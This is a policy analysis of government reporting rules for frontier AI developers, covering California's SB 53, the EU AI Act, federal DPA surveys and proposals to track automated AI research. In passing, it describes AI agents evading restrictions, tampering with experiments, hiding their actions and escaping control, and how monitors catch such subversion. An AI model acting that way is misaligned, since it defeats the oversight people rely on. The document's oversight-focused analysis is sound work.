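In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to assess the risk of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control from each new model, and to assign the model one of three tiers for each risk. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company then released GPT-5.6, a preview of that model and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of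 at least three violations.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level. But the Midas Project says the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just demonstrated.

The accusation looks strong under the text of SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own framework and summarize the results of the assessments that framework calls for. OpenAI could argue that it did the assessments but presented them differently. If a court counted three violations, it could impose at most $3 million in penalties. The dispute also shows a weakness in letting companies write their own rules, because a developer with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse.

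California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53. He opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. When he sued the company in November, the complaint's cover cited only older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

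Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This is his account, but BIS could face the same difficulty under section 705. A company that wants to resist can send an incomplete answer, and the government must then decide whether going to court is worth the time.

The incidents led California to reconsider the law within its first year. In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations for safety standards set by the state instead of by companies, wider incident reporting, and power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Lawmakers introduced AI bills on the first day of the new session in December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

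### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can add a model trained with less computation based on its abilities or reach, and a developer can argue that its model does not belong in the group.

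A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With 30,000 chips, the 96-day run in the earlier example would cross 10^25 operations on its tenth day, but the developer would know much earlier that this would happen. If it settled its plans in February for a run starting on June 2, it would arguably have to notify the Commission by early March, weeks before BIS would have heard under its proposed quarterly rule.

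The developer must keep technical documentation of the model's design, training process, computation, energy use and test results, and give it to the Commission on request. It must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property or the environment.

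Many developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code of practice that makes these duties more specific. Under the code, they have two days to report major disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must also send the Commission a report on each model's risks, normally before release. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it meets the duties.

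The Commission can demand any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are inadequate, it can examine the model, and it can require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

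These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. In November 2025, it proposed simplifying the AI Act, which included delaying the separate rules on high-risk uses but not these duties. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has protected employees who report violations.

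The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer under these rules yet, and it keeps the reports it receives confidential, so there is little evidence of how it uses them. The AI Act applies mainly to models that companies offer in the EU. Unlike SB 53, it generally excludes models that a company uses only for its own internal processes.

### Duplicate filings and federal pre-emption

From 2027, a developer could have to report one accident to four governments. Suppose it discovers on March 1 that it lost control of a model and someone was seriously hurt, and after an investigation concludes on March 4 that this was a critical safety incident. Its report to New York would be due on March 7, and its reports to California and, under the code, to the Commission would be due on March 16. Illinois also requires a report. Much of the text could be the same, but lawyers would have to check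 each law's definitions.

California and New York can both reduce this work by accepting a federal standard for incident reports in place of their own. New York's new office can approve federal laws or guidance for this purpose, according to Davis Polk, and California's Office of Emergency Services can do so if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent to SB 53's. The task force's October demand would be a poor candidate because it does not define an incident. The practices that NIST published that month are more precise. They are voluntary, but California could give them legal force by approving them, because under SB 53 a developer that chooses to comply through approved federal guidance violates state law if it fails to meet that guidance.

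A section 705 survey could also raise a duplication problem, because BIS can't ask for data that is already available from another responsible agency. If BIS asked about internal use, a developer could argue that California already has the developer's assessments. BIS could reply that the confidential summaries California receives are neither adequate nor available to BIS. That seems the better argument unless California agrees to share them.

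Several law firms think the state laws already work as national rules. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them a "de facto national framework". Developers are unlikely to build a separate model for each state. Critics object that a few state legislatures should not set policy for a national industry, especially where national security is involved.

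President Trump shares that objection, but his December 2025 order on state AI laws does not override them. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that any challenge would need further action by an agency or a court. Congress could override the laws directly, and Newsweek reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would pre-empt for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026. If Congress passed it without an equivalent federal reporting duty, officials could lose the states' reports. EU law would still apply to American developers that sell in the EU.

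### Statutes compared with a section 705 survey

| | Section 705 survey | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal durability | Depends on Congress renewing the DPA and a President wanting to use it | SB 53 has no expiration date, but Congress could pre-empt all three laws | Permanent unless the EU amends it |
| Speed of adoption | Under three months from the 2023 order to the first survey | SB 53 took effect three months after signing; Illinois audits start 18 months after | More than five years from proposal to enforcement |
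| Scope of questions | Anything needed to administer the DPA, with some legal doubt about safety | Subjects listed in the law | Listed documents, plus anything needed to check compliance |
| Confidentiality | Officials who leak answers commit a crime | SB 53 exempts incident and internal-use reports from records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| Penalties | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both; contempt of court | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
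| Power to act on answers | None | SB 53 allows fines but not an order to stop | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

The best argument for legislation is that it survives a change of president. President Trump ended the federal plan for quarterly reports on his first day in office, but he could not repeal SB 53. A legislature can also openly ask whether a model is dangerous, whereas BIS had to justify each question on defense grounds. Only legislation can create new protection for whistleblowers or give officials power to act on what they learn.

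Although SB 53 is a statute, a developer could still challenge it as compelled speech, relying on *NetChoice v. Bonta*. The challenge would be stronger in one respect than one against BIS, because SB 53 makes companies publish summaries of their risk assessments instead of giving them only to officials.

Supporters of existing powers point to the delays and compromises of legislation. Almost two years passed between SB 1047's introduction and SB 53 taking effect, and SB 53 did not cover the first major incident. BIS can change its questions from one survey to the next, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to who must report, which the Legislature must then pass. BIS can also ask about training runs and computing clusters, which SB 53 leaves out.

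*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an evidence dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in bad rules if they act too soon or leave the public exposed if they wait. The report defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better laws later. A survey could also do this, and sooner. If BIS had asked every developer in early 2026 how often it had lost control of a model during testing, lawmakers might have learned before the Hugging Face attack that SB 53's definition of an incident was too narrow. This would have required the companies to notice the escapes themselves and BIS to pass their answers on to lawmakers.

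## Proposed quarterly reports on the automation of AI research

The 2023 executive order treated large training runs as the most important events to report to officials. By 2026, concern had shifted to how companies use AI systems between training runs to write code, run experiments and analyze the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported in January that AI systems were increasingly integral to research at leading companies, and that some observers took this as a sign that full automation was coming.

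Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. About 30,000 AI agents were running on the company's internal platform at any moment, and they made more than a billion decisions that month.

All of this happens inside the company, before any release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which describes the company's position in mid-July, covers an unreleased system called Model 2 that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A government that examined only models awaiting release would not have looked at it. Requiring companies to report the total number of operations used in training wouldn't help much either. If AI agents find a more efficient way to train, a company can build a much stronger model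 with the same number of operations, and its notice to the government would look the same as the previous one.

Nobody yet knows how much automation speeds up AI progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, set out the conflicting evidence in August 2026. In a simple forecast, METR projected that AI would do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in what models could do. Research can stay slow even when AI does most of it, for example if experiments must wait for chips. An overseer would therefore need to measure both the automation and its effects.

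### The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation

The most detailed proposal for compulsory reports is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's August 2026 plan for a federal law. It combines government safety standards and examinations with a separate reporting program for automated AI research. The program is separate partly because the group thinks automation could make every other danger grow too fast for standards to keep pace. The group also expects human oversight to shrink as automation grows, which would leave less time to set up a reporting system.

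The plan covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The spending test would cover a new laboratory with rich investors and no sales, which California's revenue test does not. But a company that automated its research with a model rented from someone else would not have to file until it began a very large training run of its own.

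The reports are modeled on those that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each developer would file confidentially every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it has automated its research. Congress would set four broad categories of disclosure, and the regulator would write the detailed measurement rules. The reports would rely mainly on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. Developers' own estimates, such as the hours of human research that AI replaced, would only supplement these figures.

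Developers would also report how much of the AI's work a person reviews, and whether that review meets a legal test of meaningful oversight. One condition of this test is that the AI's output is small and slow enough for a supervisor to assess each distinct action. Anthropic could not meet this condition if every agent decision counted as an action, because a person who spent one second on each of a billion decisions would need almost 32 years without a break. The regulator would have to define an action as something larger, such as a finished experiment, or accept review of a sample.

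The four-day notice also suits automation poorly, because automation tends to grow gradually, whereas a public company's urgent filings mostly concern events with a date, such as a merger or the departure of a chief executive. If Anthropic's AI-led share rose steadily from 1 to 26 percent over six months, it gained about four percentage points a month, and no single day brought a material change. A rule could require a filing for every five-point increase, or about every five weeks at that rate. It could also require one for specific events, such as letting agents start training runs without approval. That requirement would be easier to enforce because a company has to decide on such events.

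If a filing were worrying, the regulator could examine the developer's internal records or hire an accredited private firm to do so. It could also tighten the developer's reporting duties and use what it learned in the next set of safety standards. The plan also includes an emergency power to halt dangerous work, but an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. A developer would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone or for an error it found and corrected in good faith.

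The public would get an annual report that combines the developers' figures, plus summaries of the filings on safety, evaluation and oversight. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

The group returned to the subject in October with a framework that would show the government how developers use AI to build new models. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out that the framework came out while Jay Clayton's task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

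### Two alternatives

IFP would rely on companies to publish most of the same information voluntarily. Its list includes how much AI research each company delegates to AI, how often people intervene, how the company divides computing power among tasks, and how far its internal models are ahead of public ones. IFP argues that rivals in the United States and China probably already know most of the technical facts, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial secrecy. The same argument could justify a legal duty to publish these metrics, but IFP opposes one because it wants to avoid creating a regulatory system that officials or a few companies could misuse.

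IFP wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks, and it points to three bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to give the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, much as California already requires. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research. The third bill would protect whistleblowers.

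The two groups disagree mainly about what companies will volunteer. Anthropic's September figures show that at least one company will publish a lot without being legally required to, and its rivals may feel pressure to follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups told the Senate that month that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. Publication lets outside experts check the reasoning, but a company can include details in a confidential filing that it would never publish.

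Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than both groups in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His outline for legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. It would also let the government block risky training, and would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that an established company would benefit from rules it helped to write.

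| | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Institute for Progress | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on automated research | Compulsory quarterly filings, mostly confidential | Voluntary publication | Mandatory risk assessments |
| Outside checks | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private firms | Government staff placed in companies | Outside testers and resident evaluators |
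| Power to intervene | Binding standards and emergency orders | Guidelines prepared in advance | Power to block training, and a waiting period |

Amodei's waiting period would depend on officials knowing when a company had finished a much stronger model and whether its agents had begun using it for research. Evaluators inside the company could find this out more easily than someone reading a quarterly form, but they would need access to the relevant computer systems and might become too close to the staff they were watching.

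### Which measures an auditor could check

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 metrics and examined how feasible and how sensitive most of them were. They considered four promising for confidential reports to governments: how companies divide their computing power, the share of research spending that goes to computing, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and attempts by AI systems to subvert research. For these four and three of their other metrics, the table shows whether an auditor could compare a company's answer with records it keeps for another purpose.

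| Measure | Records an auditor could use | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Division of computing power | Job logs and cloud bills | The company decides which jobs count as autonomous |
| Computing's share of research spending | Accounts and payroll | It rises when a company buys more chips, whether or not AI replaces anyone |
| Number of researchers | Payroll | It can grow with automation, while people are still needed for the remaining tasks |
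| Actions that AI may take without approval | System settings and their history | Staff may approve the other actions without looking |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Some memos and approval forms | Staff may understate it |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Alerts and incident files | Better monitoring finds more of them |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Very few | People misjudge their own productivity |

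The financial figures are the easiest to verify but the least informative about automation. Suppose a company spends $8 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on researchers, so computing is 80 percent of the total. If it raises its computing budget to $18 billion and keeps the same staff, the share rises to 90 percent. An auditor could confirm both numbers without learning whether AI had taken over any research tasks.

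A count of subversion attempts is much more relevant, but it could make the most careful company look worst. A developer that monitors every agent may report 200 attempts while one that monitors a tenth of them reports 20, even if their models behave identically. The count is informative only if the company also reports how much activity it monitors and how reliably the monitors work. Chan and colleagues suggest testing the monitors' reliability by instructing an AI system to sabotage a copy of the research environment and recording how often the monitors catch it.

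Metrics are more informative in combination. More AI involvement in high-stakes decisions might be harmless by itself, but would be alarming if defects in the AI's work were also rising.

### How two companies could count the same work differently

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). It also reported that its AI progress had not accelerated significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code.

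A code change is one edit to a company's software, whatever its size, so the figure measures how often people took part but not how much they did. It also leaves out decisions that never appear in code, such as which experiment to run.

Suppose two companies each make 100 code changes. At both, agents complete 12 without help, write 60 after a one-sentence request from an engineer, and write the other 28 together with engineers. If one company counts a request as steering, it will report that 88 percent of changes needed a human, while the other will report 28 percent if it counts only changes that a person helped to write.

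Counting lines of code would give a third figure. If the 12 independent changes averaged 5,000 lines each and the other 88, which involved people, averaged 200, those 88 would make up only about 23 percent of the lines. A company could also alter a percentage based on the number of changes by splitting large changes into smaller ones.

Anthropic's 26 percent comes from a different scale, which Epoch AI devised and which has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, which Anthropic calls AI-led, a person sets a broad goal, Claude does most of the work, and people supervise, check it and make the final decision. Google would probably count such work as steered by a human. Anthropic found no work at the highest level, so by Google's measure it might report close to 100 percent human-steered work and look less automated than Google.

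The reported share also depends on which total the company uses. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6 percent of its research computing to safety, or about 12 percent counting only AI-driven research. If a survey question were loosely worded, Anthropic could honestly give either figure. According to 吕, Anthropic acknowledged that the line between AI assistance and AI leadership is subjective, and that comparing laboratories would require a common method and outside verification.

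### Five sample questions

A useful questionnaire would define its terms and ask for records as well as totals. The five questions below cover one quarter. Work counts as autonomous here if an AI agent chose and carried out the steps without a person approving each one, even if a person set the goal.

| Question | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| What share of your research computing went to autonomous work, and what share of that was safety research? | Job logs, cloud bills, the rule used to classify jobs, and 100 jobs that officials choose at random |
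| Which unreleased models did your staff or agents use for research, and when did each use begin? | Access records, and results on the same tests for each model and your best public one |
| What can agents do without human approval, and what did you change this quarter? | System settings at the start and end of the quarter, with the date and approver of each change |
| What share of agents' work did a person examine before you used it in a training run or in your main software? | Review logs with times, and a list of serious defects found afterwards |
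| How often did an agent evade a restriction, tamper with an experiment or hide what it did? | Every incident file, a random sample of alerts including those dismissed, the share of activity monitored, and results of planted sabotage tests |

Random selection matters because a company that picks its own examples will tend to pick reassuring ones. The request for dismissed alerts addresses the same problem. Anthropic's monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and after automatic filtering and a preliminary review, about 50 of the most serious went to people. That may be a sensible use of staff time, but an official who saw only those 50 could not judge whether the process had missed something in the rest.

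The time records in the fourth answer would help officials tell a real review from a quick approval. An engineer who approved 300 changes in an hour spent an average of 12 seconds on each. But a fast approval is not always careless, because some changes are trivial and tests may already have checked them.

No question requires a company to say whether it thinks its research is safe, which avoids some of the legal objections to compelled opinions. The drawback is that officials need enough expertise to interpret the answers themselves.

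### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR compare the company's published claims with some of its unpublished evidence, which is the best test yet of how much officials could trust self-reports.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far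 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The withheld examples also led the reviewers to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The company's public statements may all have been accurate, but a regulator who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. Summaries alone, such as those California receives on internal use, have the same weakness.

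METR then looked at automated research specifically, with much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. A company that judges itself against its own threshold has an interest in the result, and here informed outsiders were less sure of the company's conclusion.

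Uncertainty remained even with access to confidential evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it. A federal agency with the same records would face the same difficulty, probably with fewer experts.

Readers of that assessment can't judge most of the evidence for themselves, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help other developers move faster. That is a strong reason to keep such details from rivals, but not from an agency that can protect them, so it is one of the better arguments for confidential filings over IFP's voluntary publication.

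The reviews also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company could have vetoed the entire October review, but it neither did so nor redacted any of it, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in an earlier pilot, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so Anthropic is not the only company willing to let outsiders in. But a developer with something to hide could decline, or withdraw before the next review, unless the request were compulsory.

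### What section 705 could support today

The government could obtain much of this information under the DPA while the act remains in force. Questions about computing power and the speed of research are the easiest to defend legally, while those about human review and misbehaving agents are harder.

| Part of the proposals | Under section 705 | Need for a new statute |
|---|---|---|
| One-time survey with the five questions | Probably available, with some doubt about the fourth and fifth | None, though Congress could remove the doubt |
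| Quarterly filings | The text allows repeated reports, but BIS has never finalized such a system for AI | Needed for filings that survive a change of president or a lapse in the act |
| Notice within four business days | Possible by regulation, if BIS defines the events precisely | Would put the duty on firmer ground |
| Examination of records | Officials can inspect books and premises | Needed for permanent examiners with their own budget and for accredited private firms |
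| Annual aggregate report | BIS already publishes combined survey results | Needed to guarantee publication |
| Penalties for false answers | A general criminal law already covers knowing lies to federal agencies | Needed for fines large enough to deter a frontier developer |
| Safety standards, halts and waiting periods | Not available | Essential |
| Whistleblower protection | Not available | Essential |

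Even where section 705 lets BIS ask a question, it may not let BIS use the answer as reformers intend. If a filing showed that agents were changing training runs without human review, BIS could ask for more records and could probably alert other agencies, but it couldn't order the company to restore the review. Under the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the same filing could lead to an examination against a binding standard and, in an emergency, to an order to stop.

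BIS could still send the five questions once, before Congress decides on a permanent system. If two developers classified the same kind of job differently, officials could see this in the sampled records and correct the definition. Without these answers, lawmakers would have to choose definitions based on little more than the figures companies have published, which they calculated in different ways.

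## Whether reporting slows development

A duty to report could slow a developer in four ways. Its staff could spend time answering questions instead of building models. It might have to wait for officials to reply or give permission. Its managers could become cautious about what they test or write down. It could also lose secrets to a leak, or lose investors who fear one. A survey can cause any of these problems except the wait, which comes with reviews and licenses.

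| Cause of delay | Survey or standing report | Pre-release review | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | Preparing answers | Preparing answers and helping government testers | Applying, and proving that the model meets the conditions |
| Waiting | None required | Until the testers finish | Until officials approve |
| Caution about tests and records | Likely if bad results lead to trouble | Weaker, because officials run their own tests | Strongest, because a bad result can block the model |
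| Lost secrets or investment | Officials hold sensitive answers | Officials also have access to the model | Investors also risk a refusal |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed a quarterly rule that set deadlines for companies to answer questions but did not require them to wait for approval. In the earlier example, the developer could start its 96-day run on June 2 while BIS was still waiting for corrected answers. A nervous company might hold off until the questions stopped, especially after seeing the government force Fable 5 offline in June 2026. But it would be reacting to the government's export controls, not to the survey.

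Waiting can cost far more than filling in forms. At the earlier price of $2 per chip per hour, the 30,000 chips in that example cost $1.44 million a day, so leaving them idle for 30 days would waste about $43 million. In practice, the company would use the chips for other experiments, but its new model would still be late. Some people want this delay, and it is the purpose of Dario Amodei's proposed wait between models.

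A leak from a government office might not slow AI development overall, because a rival that obtained a training method would move faster. Progress would slow later if companies invested less in research because they expected to lose the results. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) recommends that companies share details of how they build their models only with the government, and share safety information more widely. Restricting those details would reduce the risk from rivals but not from hackers.

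### Hours and cost per company

BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the quarterly reports. It thought that up to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, so the average would be at least 333 hours per company, or about two months of one person's work. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) mistakenly took 333 hours to be the most that BIS expected of each company.

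Converting hours into dollars requires a wage. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes an official California study of privacy rules that used $56.40 an hour, a blend of the pay of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers. That figure is probably too low for AI reports, because the Chamber expected the work to involve people who run computing infrastructure, build models and red-team them. The table therefore also shows an assumed cost of $300 an hour, or about $620,000 a year for a full-time engineer. It compares each result with $100 million, the yearly training spending at which the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation would start to cover a developer.

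| True burden | Hours per company per year | Cost at $56.40 an hour | Share of $100 million | Cost at $300 an hour | Share of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As BIS estimated | 333 | $18,800 | 0.02% | $100,000 | 0.1% |
| Ten times the estimate | 3,333 | $188,000 | 0.2% | $1 million | 1% |
| Fifty times the estimate | 16,667 | $940,000 | 0.9% | $5 million | 5% |

Even the highest cost in the table would be only 0.5 percent of a $1 billion training budget.

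CCIA wrote in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) that BIS's figure "vastly underestimates" the time involved, and the Chamber reported a similar view from its members. Neither group gave its own estimate, although several companies had answered the January 2024 survey by then and must have known roughly how long it took. BIS had already allowed about 20 times as many hours for an AI developer as for a chip company in its 2022 survey. If the true burden were 50 times what BIS allowed for AI developers, each developer would need eight people working on the reports all year.

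Dollars are also a poor measure of delay, because a company can't quickly hire replacements for its most skilled staff. Suppose 20 people spend six weeks testing a model before its release, and all the reporting work falls on them, spread evenly over the year. If reporting takes as long as BIS estimates, they would lose less than 1 percent of their time and finish about eight hours late. If it takes ten times as long, they would finish three or four days late, and if it takes fifty times as long, four weeks late.

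A four-week delay would be serious, but it would happen only if the reporting burden were extremely high and the company assigned all the work to the wrong people. BIS could also reduce the burden. CCIA asked it to develop a standard questionnaire through open consultation, collect only essential facts, and give consistent guidance on measuring computation. If the questions stayed the same, a company could set up its records once and reuse most of the work every quarter.

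### When several governments ask

In its *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55 Establishing Reporting Requirements* (2024), the trade group SIIA urged BIS to harmonize its reporting requirements with those that other jurisdictions were developing. A revived federal rule would now come on top of laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union.

AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* gives a rough estimate that complying with New York's RAISE Act would take a frontier developer between 1,070 and 2,810 hours in the first year. The figures came from leading language models that the author asked to read the act. This is weak evidence because the models had no records of what companies actually spend. The author had earlier found that such estimates were often close to official ones, though with higher continuing costs, but official estimates can also be wrong.

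The higher figure can still serve as a pessimistic assumption. If complying with each of the four laws took 2,810 hours a year and no work carried over from one to another, a developer would spend 11,240 hours a year on them. That is five to six full-time jobs and would cost $634,000 at $56.40 an hour or $3.4 million at $300.

The real total should be lower because the laws overlap and companies already do some of the required work. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice.

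The remaining differences mostly take up lawyers' time. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's deadline for reporting an incident depends on a "reasonable belief" standard, while California's runs from discovery. A company's lawyers may therefore have to answer two slightly different questions about the same accident while its engineers are still trying to fix the problem.

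Congress could remove much of the duplication. Under the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a company that complied with federal law would also satisfy any state requirement that covered the same conduct and was no more protective than the federal law. States could still set more protective requirements, so some separate filings would remain.

A shared form would help with those and would not need an act of Congress. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that NIST or a nongovernmental body work with developers on a common language for reporting dangerous abilities. Governments could build on this by agreeing on core questions, such as which model was involved, what happened and when the company found out. Each could add a page for its own requirements. The EU would be the hardest to include because its definitions come from a different law, but even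 a form covering only the American states would save work.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

A fixed computation threshold will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. At $2 per chip per hour, the 96-day run on 30,000 chips costs about $138 million. If the price halved twice, a start-up could cross 10^26 operations for about $35 million. The 333 hours of paperwork would matter more to a company with a few dozen employees than to a large one. BIS expected the number of covered companies to grow, but said it would update the thresholds over time and that this might limit the growth.

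The spending test proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would protect such a start-up automatically, since it would need about three of these runs in a year to reach $100 million. The group also proposes that the regulator review the computation threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a definition based on what models can do. Both ideas are better than keeping the threshold unchanged. But raising it too far would exempt small developers whose models were just as dangerous as the largest models of a few years earlier.

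Some companies might change their plans to avoid a threshold. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* reports a concern that developers will stay just below 10^26 operations, or arrange their business to stay under the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The developer with 30,000 chips could avoid the computation threshold by ending its run two days early. It would give up about 2 percent of the computation, which would hardly weaken the model. The main effect would be that officials received no report on it. A company that needed several times as much computation to compete could not avoid the threshold this way.

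Companies below a threshold can face some work too. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and estimate the total computation used for each. This should be easy for a company with one model, but harder for one that has adapted dozens of models from other developers, who may not publish the figures.

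Developers of open-weight models don't control the copies that other people download and modify. The Center for Data Innovation asked BIS to consider adjusting the reports for open-source models so that reporting didn't stifle them. A sensible adjustment would be to make developers report only on their own training and testing, so that they wouldn't have to keep track of what other people do with the models.

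### Why a company might test less

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* warns that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A company that does not test for a dangerous ability has no result to report. The paper adds that disclosure can damage a developer's reputation and expose it to lawsuits, and that a developer may hesitate if its competitors do not have to take the same risk.

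A company could benefit from this even if it ran the test and reported the results honestly. Suppose a model can write a working attack on a water utility's control system in 5 percent of attempts. A company that makes 200 attempts will almost certainly see at least one succeed, but one that makes five has a 77 percent chance of seeing none.

Companies can also choose which version of a model to test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that developers' safety reports rarely covered a model both before and after they added safeguards. A test with the safeguards in place may show only that the model refuses to help, and it reveals little about what a thief could do after removing the safeguards from stolen model weights.

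If a company expects to hand its documents to officials or a court, managers may tell engineers to discuss their worries in person instead of writing them down. That could slow development directly, because later teams would have to rediscover what earlier ones had learned.

Developers still have reasons to keep testing. A flaw they miss can cause an accident that costs far more than a report, and a company that tested thoroughly will find it easier to defend itself afterwards. These reasons are weaker for dangers that would mostly hurt other people, such as an attack on a utility that isn't a customer, and those are the dangers the government most needs to know about.

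The most direct remedy is to require tests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* proposes standard testing guidelines and compulsory disclosure of the risks a model poses before safeguards are added. A law could also require a minimum number of attempts. But a fixed list of tests goes out of date, and companies may run only the tests on it.

Section 705 mentions reports, records and inspections but not experiments, so BIS probably could not use it to order a test. BIS could still ask how many attempts a company made in its own tests, which safeguards were on, and which tests the company considered but did not run. Knowing the number of attempts would help officials interpret a result, since no successes in five attempts means very little.

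Outsiders can also make it riskier for developers to avoid testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that government examiners inspect developers' safety practices, which could reveal that a company had not run the tests it promised. IAPS recommended that BIS accept voluntary reports from third parties. An outside researcher who found a dangerous ability the developer had missed could then tell the government directly.

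The other main remedy is to reduce the legal risk companies take by reporting honestly. Supporters disagree about how much protection to give. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbors, which would protect developers from legal liability arising from their participation, as some environmental and financial rules do. The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation would not penalize truthful disclosures, but it gives companies no immunity from lawsuits under state law. A broad safe harbor would encourage more candor, but it could leave victims of a known danger without compensation. Protecting only the contents of a report would avoid this.

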